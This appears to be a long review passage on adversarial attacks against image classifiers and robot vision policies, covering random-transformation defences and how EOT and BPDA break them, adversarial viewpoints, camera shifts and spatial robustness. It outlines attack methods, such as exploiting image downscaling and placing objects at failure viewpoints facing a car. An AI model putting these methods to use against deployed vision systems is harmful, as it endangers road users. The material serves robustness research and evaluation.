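| Strongest input transformations | over 60% | 0% | EOT with BPDA |

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's attack on random resizing produced the chosen wrong label for every picture, even when they required the classifier to be wrong in all ten random draws. They limited each change to about 8 brightness levels out of 255, while the original 32.8% came from a fast sign attack with a limit of 10. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

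They concluded that the earlier attack had overfitted to its 21 patterns, which EOT avoids by drawing new ones at every step. EOT does not need to go through all 12,528 patterns, because a random sample is enough to estimate their average gradient. They also reject the time an attack takes as a measure of safety, writing that a defence is no more robust if attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

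The random resizing also covered a narrower range of scales than a moving camera produces. Going from 299 to 330 pixels changes the scale by a factor of 1.10, the same as driving from 60 m to about 54 m from a sign. The flat images from the EOT paper tolerated a factor of 1.56. A printed pattern that works over a car's whole approach would therefore have to withstand far more rescaling than this defence applies.

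Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list several signs that an apparently robust defence may only be hiding its gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- Random search finds adversarial images where gradient methods find none.
- Some images resist even when the attacker may change them without limit.

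The first sign comes from random resizing, where accuracy was 32.8% under the fast attack and 62.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. This is only a hint, because the attacks did not have the same limit on how much they could change the image.

The same weakness appears in models that label every pixel of a scene. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that random transformations seemed to protect such a model until the attack averaged the gradient over ten random draws of the transformation. Against that attack, random blurring and JPEG compression helped only marginally, and random colour changes did not help.

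### A barrage of transformations

*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff and colleagues, 2019) combined many individually weak transformations into one defence, BaRT, designed with EOT in mind. For each picture, software applies a random selection of transformations, such as zooming, swirling, added noise and colour shifts, in random order and at random strengths. The paper reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work under attack. A machine-generated summary on NVIDIA's developer site puts the result at 57.1% when the correct label only has to be among the classifier's top five guesses. The defence it was compared with must then have scored about 2.4%, so the ratio looks more impressive than the accuracy.

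Unlike the earlier groups, they attacked their own defence with EOT and BPDA, using up to 40 draws per step. They also measured how closely the direction of each attack step matched the previous one, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.374 with one transformation and 0.016 with ten, which they took as evidence that no single perturbation can work against so many combinations.

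But the steps would also look unrelated if a good perturbation existed and the gradient estimates were too noisy to reveal it.

### Why too few draws overstate robustness

Write *g* for the true average gradient and *ĝₙ* for the attacker's estimate from *n* independent random draws. If the gradient of a single draw has variance σ² around *g*, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\hat g_n-g\|^2\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

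For an attack that moves each pixel up or down by a fixed amount, what matters is whether the estimate has the right sign. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the classifier's error by 0.1 on average, but that this effect varies between draws with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a single step does as follows:

| Draws per step | Chance of the right direction | Share of the full effect |
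|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 | 62% | 25% |
| 40 | 74% | 47% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The last column is lower because moves in the wrong direction cancel moves in the right one. With ten draws, each step loses three quarters of its possible effect. The attacker can compensate by taking more steps, since the random errors tend to cancel while the consistent part adds up. But if a test uses few draws and few steps, the attack fails and the defence appears to work.

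This suggests another way to interpret the 0.016 for BaRT. If the true gradient hardly changed between steps and all the disagreement came from sampling noise, raising the similarity to 0.5 would take about 2,500 draws per step instead of 40. This calculation is too simplified to prove that a successful perturbation existed, but it shows that an attack using 40 draws could easily have missed one.

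*Stochastic Security* (2020) notes that evaluations typically used 10 to 30 draws, and raises a related problem with scoring the result. A randomised classifier can give different labels to the same picture, so a fair test has to average enough predictions to find the label it gives most often. Averaging too few can make a defence look worse than it is. A classifier that is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten tries. If one mistake counts as a successful attack, random errors will be scored as successful attacks. Whether one mistake should count depends on the system, since some let an attacker submit the same picture repeatedly.

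### Re-testing BaRT

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT because its designers could not release their code or trained model. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They first examined how the original evaluation approximated gradients, which was to use a small neural network to imitate each transformation.

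| How the attacker obtained gradients | Accuracy of full BaRT |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% |
| Imitating networks for most transformations | 52.3% |
| Pretending the transformations change nothing | 36.5% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, imitating networks elsewhere | 25.2% |

Attacks that used the imitating networks did worse than attacks that ignored the transformations. One reason is that each output pixel of such a network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away. Cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel picture moves many pixels much further than that, so the network cannot imitate it. The original evaluation therefore probably overstated BaRT's robustness. The exact percentages do not apply to the original results, because this test used a reconstruction and far fewer classes.

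Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to improve the defence. They kept only transformations with exact gradients and used an automated search to find the most robust settings. The tuned defence kept 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette against the standard EOT attack, but only 6.3% against a stronger attack they developed.

When both attacks used ten draws per step, the gap between them was nearly the same, because the stronger attack made the gradient less noisy. Standard EOT computes the error separately for each draw and then averages. The stronger attack averages the classifier's raw scores first, then measures how far the highest-scoring wrong label is ahead of the right one. It also gives more weight to the parts of the gradient that vary less between draws, and uses momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. If each step keeps 90% of the previous momentum, the result is about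 as steady as an average over 19 steps, or about 190 draws, provided that the picture changes little in that time.

Momentum alone lowered accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum lowered it to 51%. Even the full attack needed more than a thousand steps before its effect levelled off, so a short test would have missed much of it.

On CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, standard EOT reduced accuracy to 33.8%, close to the stronger attack's 29.9%. Testing with standard EOT therefore overstated robustness by 4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 64 on the other dataset. Reporting the number of draws is useful but does not show whether there were enough. A better check is to add draws and steps until accuracy stops falling, then try a different optimiser.

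### When randomness helps

Random transformations did help on CIFAR-10. An ordinary classifier had 0% accuracy under attack, while the randomized one kept 29.9% against the strongest attack that Sitawarin and colleagues tried. Adding adversarial training, which means training on adversarial images with their correct labels, raised this to 41.3%. But adversarial training without randomness reached 45% to 47%. On Imagenette, the combination reached only 8.7%, while adversarial training alone reached 33% to 37%. The researchers attribute the combination's poor results to the attack used in training, which had to be short to limit computation and so produced weak adversarial images.

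Gao, Shumailov and colleagues report in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that most randomised defences have too little randomness to stop even standard projected gradient descent. An attacker may not need EOT against those defences.

They also describe a trade-off between robustness and invariance. A classifier must give the same answer to a clean picture under every transformation to stay accurate, and designers often retrain it on transformed pictures for that purpose. But the defence works only if the transformation changes how the classifier responds to a perturbation. A completely invariant classifier will also give the same answer to an adversarial picture under every transformation, so a perturbation that works once will always work. The conflict may be only partial, since Luo and colleagues found that classifiers tolerated shifts of an object much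 better than shifts of a perturbation. A defender would want to keep that difference while adding more randomness, and Gao's slides recommend looking for ways to separate robustness from invariance.

According to the slides, these defences still make black-box attacks (those without access to the model's internals) harder. This is the best reason to use them in a commercial product, because its attackers often lack that access. But the defences probably help less against physical attacks than digital tests suggest, because a perturbation that works across many distances already tolerates rescaling. Halving the resolution had little effect on Lu and colleagues' multi-view stop-sign patterns.

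*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), which appeared a few months after the re-test, still calls BaRT one of the few defences to have withstood attacks tailored to it. That is hard to accept given the drop from 52% to 25% with better gradients. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) gives the more plausible general rule that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason to include it. In 2024, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking* still listed resistance to EOT attacks as a problem for future work on preprocessing defences.

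### When the resizing step is the weakness

Resizing can also help an attacker. Many vision systems shrink large pictures to the model's input size, and the simplest methods keep some pixels and discard the rest. Shrinking a picture to a quarter of its width and height this way keeps one pixel in 16. An attacker who knows which pixels the software keeps can change only those, so the full-size picture looks close to the original to a person but the model receives a different picture. The model may label that smaller picture correctly, so making the model more robust would not help. Because the attack depends on the exact resizing method and dimensions, it is a greater danger to systems that accept uploaded files than to cameras photographing a printed object. Resizing methods that average all the pixels in each block remove most of the effect, because the altered pixel then contributes only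 a sixteenth of the result. A system can also show the user the resized picture so that the substitution is visible.

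## How often do classifiers fail when only the viewpoint changes?

The attacks described so far alter an object or a picture of it. A classifier can also mislabel an unaltered object when it is photographed from an unusual viewpoint. An adversarial viewpoint is one found by searching for such failures. Published failure rates for unaltered objects range from about 20% to 97%, and much of the difference comes from which viewpoints the researchers included.

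### Random poses of everyday objects

The 97% comes from Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best: 20 vehicles and 10 street objects, such as a traffic light, each from a different ImageNet class. They rendered each object in random poses against a plain background and used Inception v3 to label the pictures.

Six numbers describe an object's pose. Three are angles: yaw turns the object about a vertical axis, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it sideways. The other three give its horizontal and vertical position in the frame and its distance from the camera. Alcorn and colleagues sampled the angles uniformly from the full circle and the distance uniformly from a range of 28 units. For the median object, the classifier gave the correct label in only 3.09% of poses. Accuracy was low in bright, medium and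 dark light.

They also took poses that the classifier had labelled correctly and changed one number at a time. They tried 100 random changes to each number, and the smallest that caused an error was typically about 10 degrees of yaw, 8 degrees of pitch or 9 degrees of roll. Replacing the yaw with a completely new value caused an error 69% of the time, and replacing the pitch, roll or distance did so more than 80% of the time.

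Someone who wants a particular wrong label can search for a pose that produces it. The search slightly changes each number that describes the pose, measures how the classifier's score for the wanted label changes, and moves the object in the direction that raises that score. This produced the wanted label in 92% of trials, compared with 78% for random search. The targets were fairly easy because they were the 50 wrong labels each object had already received most often.

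### How much of the 97% comes from the test?

Rendering probably explains few of the errors. When Alcorn and colleagues rendered the objects upright from 36 ordinary viewpoints, Inception v3 labelled 83.2% of the pictures correctly, compared with 77.5% of real ImageNet photographs. The 83.2% is somewhat inflated, because they had used the same check to choose the 30 object models. Ball-shaped objects, which they tested separately, are better evidence. These look much the same from every side, and the classifier was far more accurate on them across the whole range of poses, which suggests that viewpoint is the main cause of the errors.

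The choice of poses matters more. When pitch and roll can take any value, only about 4% of poses leave the object within 30 degrees of upright. A classifier that recognised every object in those poses and none in any other pose would therefore score about 4%, close to the published median. Road cameras record far fewer overturned buses and fallen scooters than this sampling implies.

Many of the objects were also far from the camera. The 36 ordinary views put the camera 4, 6 or 8 units from the object. At least half of the random poses put the object 14 units away or more, where it looks at most 57% as wide as from 8 units. The correct answers were concentrated at the shorter distances.

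People would presumably fail on some of these pictures too, such as the underside of a bus or a single panel that fills the frame. The paper gives no human score, and Alcorn and colleagues call labelling an arbitrary pose "an ill-posed task". The 97% figure fairly describes everything a renderer can produce, but it greatly overstates how often a classifier would fail this way on images from a road camera.

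For each object, Alcorn and colleagues chose 1,350 poses that Inception v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. Two other classifiers also mislabelled nearly all of these poses: AlexNet 99.9% and ResNet-50 99.4%. But AlexNet mislabelled 99.67% of random poses too, so selecting poses that had fooled Inception v3 made almost no difference to its error rate, and its result is weak evidence that the models share blind spots.

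The detector YOLOv3 mislabelled 75.5% of the poses in a test limited to the 13 objects whose classes it had also learned. So detectors can also fail on unusual viewpoints. But without YOLOv3's error rate on random poses, we can't tell how many of these errors it shares with Inception v3 and how many it would have made anyway.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

The 3.09% is an average over viewpoints, which can hide a bad arc just as EOT's average can. Write *xᵢ*(*v*) for the picture of object *i* from viewpoint *v*, and let *C* again equal 1 for the correct label *yᵢ* and 0 otherwise. For *N* objects,

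$$A_{\text{average}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{v\sim D}\left[C(x_i(v),y_i)\right]\qquad A_{\text{worst}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{v\in V}C(x_i(v),y_i)$$

where *D* describes how often each viewpoint occurs and *V* is the set of viewpoints under study. Worst-case accuracy is the share of objects that the classifier labels correctly from every viewpoint in *V*.

For accidents, the average matters more, because nobody chooses the viewpoint. But *D* has to reflect what cameras see, and the average should give more weight to viewpoints where a mistake would do more harm, such as views of an overturned lorry, which are rare but among the most important for a car to recognise.

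An attacker who can place an object will choose the worst position he can find. He doesn't control the camera, however, so he needs a position that keeps causing errors as the camera moves past. If *q* is the position and orientation he chooses and *c* is a point on the camera's path, his aim is

$$\max_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\text{path}}\left[1-C(x(q,c),y)\right]$$

Suppose a classifier fails on a parked trailer only from viewpoints within one 10-degree arc. Its average accuracy over a full circle is 97%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero. For a car that will pass 2 m to the side of the trailer, the viewing angle changes by only about 9 degrees between 60 m and 10 m away. If an attacker parks the trailer with the arc facing the car, the classifier could be wrong over that whole stretch, provided the failure also occurs at each distance.

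### ViewFool: finding a region of bad viewpoints

Alcorn and colleagues needed a detailed 3D model of every object. In 2022, Dong, Ruan and colleagues published ViewFool, a search that needs only photographs of the object from many sides. ViewFool uses these photographs to train a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that outputs the colour and density at each point in space. To render a new view, software follows a line from the camera through each pixel and adds up the colours along it, giving more weight to denser points and less to points hidden behind others.

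Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, describe the search and extend it. ViewFool looks for a probability distribution *p*(*v*) over viewpoints, concentrated where the classifier does badly:

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(\mathcal{R}(v)),y)\right]+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(p),\qquad \mathcal{H}(p)=-\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\left[\log p(v)\right]$$

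Here 𝓡(*v*) is the rendered picture, *f* is the classifier, and the loss 𝓛 is high when the classifier gives the correct label *y* a low probability. The entropy 𝓗 measures how spread out the distribution is.

Without the entropy term, the best solution would put all the probability on the single worst viewpoint, since an average can never exceed the maximum. A single viewpoint is a poor target because the NeRF only approximates the real object, so the classifier might fail there only because of a flaw in the reconstruction. A real camera would also never return to exactly that position. Failures across a whole region of viewpoints are more likely to occur with the real object.

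The weight λ determines how broad the region is. If *p* could take any shape, the solution would be

$$p(v)\propto\exp\left(\mathcal{L}(v)/\lambda\right)$$

Ruan and colleagues set λ to 0.01, which makes a viewpoint about 150 times less likely than one whose loss is 0.05 higher. The term therefore spreads the distribution only over viewpoints that are almost equally bad. ViewFool also restricts *p* to a single Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution around one centre.

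To find the distribution's centre and width, the software draws viewpoints from the current distribution, renders them and records the classifier's loss at each. It then shifts the distribution towards the viewpoints with higher losses and repeats. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients.

The comparison with random search shows how much an average can conceal:

| Classifier | Random search | ViewFool |
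|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 79.2% | 95.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 91.5% |
| DeiT-B | 32.3% | 80.4% |
| Swin-B | 19.9% | 73.9% |

*Share of attempts in which the classifier mislabelled an unaltered object.*

Swin-B looks more than three times as reliable as ResNet-50 under random search, but both fail most of the time in the regions that ViewFool finds. A manufacturer who tested only random viewpoints could therefore pick a good model for ordinary use without knowing about the viewpoints where it fails most often.

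The failure rates for random search are all well below 97%, partly because these viewpoints are less extreme than Alcorn and colleagues' poses. In Ruan and colleagues' experiments, the camera could go all the way round the object, but its tilt was limited and it stayed about 3 to 5 units away. The farthest distance was therefore about 1.7 times the nearest, a far smaller ratio than over a car's whole approach.

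### Training on the bad viewpoints

If a search can find viewpoints where a classifier fails, developers can add images from those viewpoints to its training data. Alcorn and colleagues tried this with AlexNet, and its error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7% on the 30 objects used in training but was still 89.2% on seven other objects. AlexNet had mostly learned to recognize those 30 objects and had learned little about viewpoints in general.

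Ruan and colleagues designed viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT) to carry over to new objects. It treats training as a contest between a search that looks for bad viewpoints and a classifier that learns to withstand them:

$$\min_{W}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{p(v_i)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{p(v_i)}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_W(\mathcal{R}(v_i)),y_i)\right]+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(p(v_i))\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the ViewFool objective for object *i*, and the outer minimisation adjusts the classifier's weights *W* to lower its loss on the viewpoints found. This is called a minimax problem.

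ViewFool took about eight hours per object on one graphics processor, which is far too slow to repeat throughout training. It also finds only one region of viewpoints where the classifier fails, although there may be several. Its replacement, GMVFool, uses a mixture of Gaussians and a faster version of NeRF, and takes about three minutes.

For ResNet-50, going from one Gaussian to five raised the entropy from −10.2 to −0.7. Having five separate regions can add at most ln 5, or about 1.6, so most of the increase must come from the regions being broader. The failure rate hardly changed, falling from 92.1% to 91.6%, so these blind spots are evidently quite wide.

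To save more time, VIAT updates the search for only one randomly chosen object per class in each round. It also draws half of each object's viewpoints from the search results for other objects in the same class. Different sofas, for example, tend to fool a classifier from similar directions, and sharing viewpoints makes it harder for the classifier to overfit to those found for a single sofa.

Ruan and colleagues created 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 ImageNet classes, using 90% for training and 10% for testing. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a transformer, on ordinary photographs and on images from viewpoints GMVFool found.

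| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, bad viewpoints | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, bad viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Plus common viewpoints | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Plus random viewpoints | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| VIAT with ViewFool | 85.7% | 58.8% | 92.7% | 82.0% |
| VIAT with GMVFool | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

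Training on bad viewpoints clearly worked better than training on random ones, and it barely reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. Using a mixture of Gaussians instead of ViewFool's single Gaussian helped much less, improving accuracy by about one point on these viewpoints and by three to five points on viewpoints found by ViewFool. GMVFool's main advantage in training is therefore its speed.

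### ImageNet-V+ and real photographs

Ruan and colleagues also used GMVFool to build ImageNet-V+, a test set of about 100,000 pictures taken from bad viewpoints. The best of 40 existing models reached only 29.4% accuracy on it. VIAT raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 11.8% to 75.5% and ResNet-50's from 15.7% to 31.3%.

The improved scores are probably too high, because VIAT trains on 900 of the 1,000 synthetic objects shown in ImageNet-V+. AlexNet's results on familiar and unfamiliar objects show how much training on the test objects can raise scores.

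Improvements on other pictures were much smaller. VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 28.2% to 39.0% on ImageNet-V, an earlier set of adversarial viewpoints. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in unusual positions, and from 64.7% to 66.0% on CO3D, which shows everyday objects from many sides. The gains on ObjectNet and CO3D may be smaller partly because many of their viewpoints were not chosen to fool a classifier. Even so, there is little evidence that VIAT would greatly reduce a classifier's errors on images from a camera in ordinary use.

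### A guaranteed range of viewpoints

A search can miss viewpoints that cause misclassification, so the group's longer paper, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), adds ViewRS, which certifies a range of viewpoints within which the predicted label cannot change.

ViewRS uses randomised smoothing. It moves the virtual camera by many small random amounts, renders each view and lets the classifier vote. If the winning label has probability *p_A* and the runner-up *p_B*, the winner stays the same for any change of viewpoint smaller than

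$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where σ is the size of the random movements and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Intuitively, a slightly different starting point produces mostly the same random views, so a large majority cannot suddenly disappear. With σ = 0.1 and a vote of 95% to 5%, the radius is 0.16.

A radius of 0.1 corresponds to a rotation of about 3, 7 or 18 degrees, depending on the axis. VIAT increased the average radius from 0.105 to 0.150 for ResNet-50 and from 0.167 to 0.201 for ViT-B/16. Ruan and colleagues used 1,000 random views per object. At their confidence level, that many views cannot certify a radius above about 0.25, so ViT-B/16 was already fairly close to the limit of the test.

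The guarantee covers only viewpoints close to one ordinary viewpoint, and the blind spots may lie well outside that range. It also applies to the vote, not to the classifier's answer on a single picture. The vote requires renders of the object from nearby positions, which a car does not have when it encounters an unfamiliar object.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text and can label an object by comparing its picture with written class names. Ruan and colleagues tested several of these models on ordinary photographs, on renders of their synthetic objects from many sides, and on the bad viewpoints in ImageNet-V+.

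| Model | Photographs | Renders from many sides | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 65.1% | 53.4% | 2.5% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 82.0% | 76.2% | 48.5% |
| BLIP-2, ViT-G/14 | 77.4% | 83.8% | 57.9% |

The last two columns show the same objects, so the difference between them comes from viewpoint alone. BLIP-2 did better on the renders than on photographs, but still lost 26 points on the viewpoints GMVFool had chosen to fool ViT-B/16. A search against BLIP-2 itself would probably find viewpoints that reduce its score further.

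The larger models did better, and none of them had been trained on the synthetic objects. But BLIP-2 dates from early 2023 and CLIP is older, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. More recent evidence comes from robots, whose control software is often built on a vision-language model.

### Robots whose camera has moved

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually adapt a large pretrained policy to a new workplace using demonstrations filmed by a fixed camera. If someone later knocks the camera, the policy receives images from a new viewpoint.

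Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies on simulated tasks such as picking up a named object. They reported that moderate changes, including camera changes, could reduce success from 95% to below 30%. Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *AnyCamVLA*, cite this as a fall from over 90% to below 30%. It is accurate for some policies but not for all:

| Policy | Original camera | Moved camera |
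|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% |

*Share of tasks completed, for five of the ten policies.*

Of the six policies that started above 90%, three fell below 30% and the other three fell to between 58% and 60%. A second camera explains part of the difference. Fei and colleagues moved only the camera that watches the scene, so a policy with another camera on the robot's wrist still had one familiar view. Without the wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT's success under camera changes fell from 59.7% to 16.8%. But the wrist camera can also shift, and Heo and colleagues found that moving it 3 cm could halve the success rate.

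These failures are not directly comparable with a classifier's wrong labels, because a robot has to work out where to put its hand as well as identify the object. Moving the camera changes how positions in the picture relate to positions on the table. In Heo and colleagues' tests on a real robot, the hand went to the right area but missed the grasp, so the policy had probably recognised the object.

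Changes of distance seem to be the hardest. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, hid the wrist camera from a policy called π0.5 and tested it with three kinds of change to the scene camera. The policy completed 45.7% of tasks when the camera pointed in a different direction, 13.2% when it moved around the scene, and only 1.1% when the camera's distance or the scale of the picture changed.

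### Recovering the lost performance

Huang and colleagues trained the policy on pairs of pictures showing the same moment from two cameras. The correct movement is the same in both, so they penalized the policy when its predictions for the two differed. Under camera changes, the policy succeeded 79.8% of the time when trained on the pairs without this penalty and 87.2% with it. Applying the penalty to pictures from different moments reduced success to 25.8%, so the correct pairing matters. The training and test cameras came from the same families of positions, but when the researchers left part of the range out of training, the benefit still extended to some of the omitted positions.

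Heo and colleagues left the policy unchanged and altered its input. A separate model takes the picture from the moved camera and renders what the original camera would have seen, at about 30 frames per second. This requires knowing where both cameras are, and it can fail if the new view hides large parts of the scene. It also needs accurate rendering. On a set of long tasks, the policy succeeded in 49.0% of attempts with no correction and 88.6% with the full method, but only 33.2% when the rendering model had not been adapted to simulated pictures.

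In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used one new demonstration of each task to adjust the policy's visual features. Rescaling and shifting those features, with about 4,000 adjustable numbers, raised the success rate from 48.5% to 87.1%. A larger adjustment to the part of the policy that processes images raised it to 90.8%. They conclude that the policy can still perform the tasks and fails mainly because moving the camera distorts its visual input.

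| Method | What it requires | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Training on paired views | 16.8% | 87.2% |
| Heo and colleagues | Known camera positions | 69.9% | 94.5% |
| Li and colleagues | One new demonstration per task | 48.5% | 90.8% |

*Success of π0.5 in simulation with a moved scene camera.*

All three groups started from π0.5, but its success rate before the fix ranged from 16.8% to 69.9% because they moved the camera in different ways and Huang and colleagues had hidden the wrist view. The table therefore doesn't show which method is best, but it suggests that developers can recover most of the loss when they can prepare for the change or adapt to it afterwards.

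The figures are also averages over sampled camera positions, and none of these groups searched for the worst position. The averages are useful for judging what happens when someone bumps a camera, but less useful when someone deliberately turns it.

On a real robot, Huang and colleagues raised the success rate on three tasks from 53.3% to 74.4%, with ten attempts per task and camera position. Heo and colleagues report that the success rate on four tasks returned to roughly what it was with the original camera, also with ten attempts per task.

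Newer policies still have trouble with camera changes. In May, *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reported the best camera result in its comparison, 69.7%, using a policy that describes movements relative to what it sees instead of in fixed coordinates. In October, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported the best overall score in its comparison, 87.8% across all seven kinds of disturbance in LIBERO-Plus. Under camera changes alone, its policy completed 60.9% of tasks, while its best competitor completed about 76%.

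## Does robustness to rotation, shift and scale predict robustness to perturbations?

Training on bad viewpoints made classifiers much better at recognising unaltered objects, but that doesn't mean it also made them harder to attack. Accuracy on rotated, shifted or rescaled pictures is easy to test and doesn't predict resistance to adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-10, researchers have trained one network that withstands most small rotations and shifts but no pixel attacks, and another that does nearly the reverse.

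### Searching through small rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, worked with flat pictures instead of 3D objects. They rotated each picture by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted it by up to roughly 10% of its width. That is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 24 pixels for ImageNet. A pixel at (*u*, *v*), measured from the centre, moves to (*u′*, *v′*), where

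$$u'=u\cos\theta-v\sin\theta+a,\qquad v'=u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta+b$$

The attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle θ and the shifts *a* and *b*. Engstrom and colleagues compared several ways of choosing them, including a gradient search of 200 steps and a grid search. The grid search tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and five values for each shift.

| How the attacker chooses | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
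|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation or shift | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random choice | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random choices | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

*Accuracy of classifiers with standard training.*

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient search did no better than a single random guess. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the classifier's loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks, and a gradient search climbs the nearest one and stops. Pixel attacks rarely have this problem, because the peaks they reach from different starting points tend to be about equally high. A grid search is easy for rotation and shift, which involve only three numbers, but pixel attacks have far too many values to adjust.

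A developer who tested rotations with a gradient attack would therefore report 63% accuracy for an ImageNet classifier whose worst-case accuracy is at most 31%. The true figure could be lower still, because the grid only tests shifts 12 pixels apart on ImageNet.

Rotating a picture also cuts off its corners, which might have removed part of the object. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border so that nothing was lost, and trained new classifiers on the bordered pictures. Grid search still reduced the ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 15.4%, so missing content does not explain the failures.

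Adding random rotations and shifts to the training pictures raised grid-search accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31.4% to 32.9% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised it to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet.

### One-pixel shifts and aliasing

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found failures from much smaller changes, without searching for the worst one. They cropped a square from each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, then moved the square by one pixel. The top label changed for 5% to 14% of the pictures, depending on the network. When they shrank the pictures to 100 pixels and placed them in a black 224-pixel frame, a one-pixel shift changed the label for 11% to 29%. Enlarging the shrunken pictures by one pixel had a similar effect. These figures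 measure instability rather than lost accuracy, because some of the changes may have corrected a mistake.

The instability is surprising because a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so shifting the picture should only shift the filters' responses. But most of these networks also subsample, keeping only some of the responses, such as every second one, to save computation. Suppose a filter responds only when a dog's eye is exactly at its centre. If the network keeps only the responses at even-numbered pixels, it will detect an eye at pixel 10 but miss one at pixel 11.

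The network's responses vary too finely for the spacing at which it samples them. This is aliasing, the same effect that turns fine stripes into a false pattern in a photograph taken from far away. Repeated subsampling makes it worse. Inception-ResNet-v2 subsamples by a combined factor of 60, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 (60²) possible shifts.

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before subsampling, but Azulay and Weiss show with a small example why this may fail in a neural network:

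| Step | Original signal | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Keep every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 |
| Remove values below 5 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 |

After subsampling, both versions add up to 8, so a network that sums its responses would give the same output for both, but after the threshold, the totals are 0 and 6. Networks redesigned to blur first still changed their label about 15% of the time in the test with small pictures. A CIFAR-10 network without subsampling was completely shift-invariant and about as accurate as an ordinary one, but this design takes too much computation for large pictures.

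Training on randomly shifted crops did not solve the problem either. Photographers usually centre an object and let it fill much of the frame, and the networks had learned to tolerate shifts mainly in pictures like that. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label for the pictures most similar to the training set, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least similar. A small sign at the edge of a road scene is probably among the least similar.

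### Training against one kind of change

Engstrom and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on pixel attacks, in which each pixel may change by at most ε. On MNIST, this training reduced grid-search accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. Shifts caused the drop, since accuracy fell from 89.8% to 34.1% under shifts alone but hardly changed under rotations alone. On CIFAR-10, grid-search accuracy rose slightly, from 2.8% to 6.0%. So training on pixel attacks can help or harm spatial robustness, but it provided little on either dataset.

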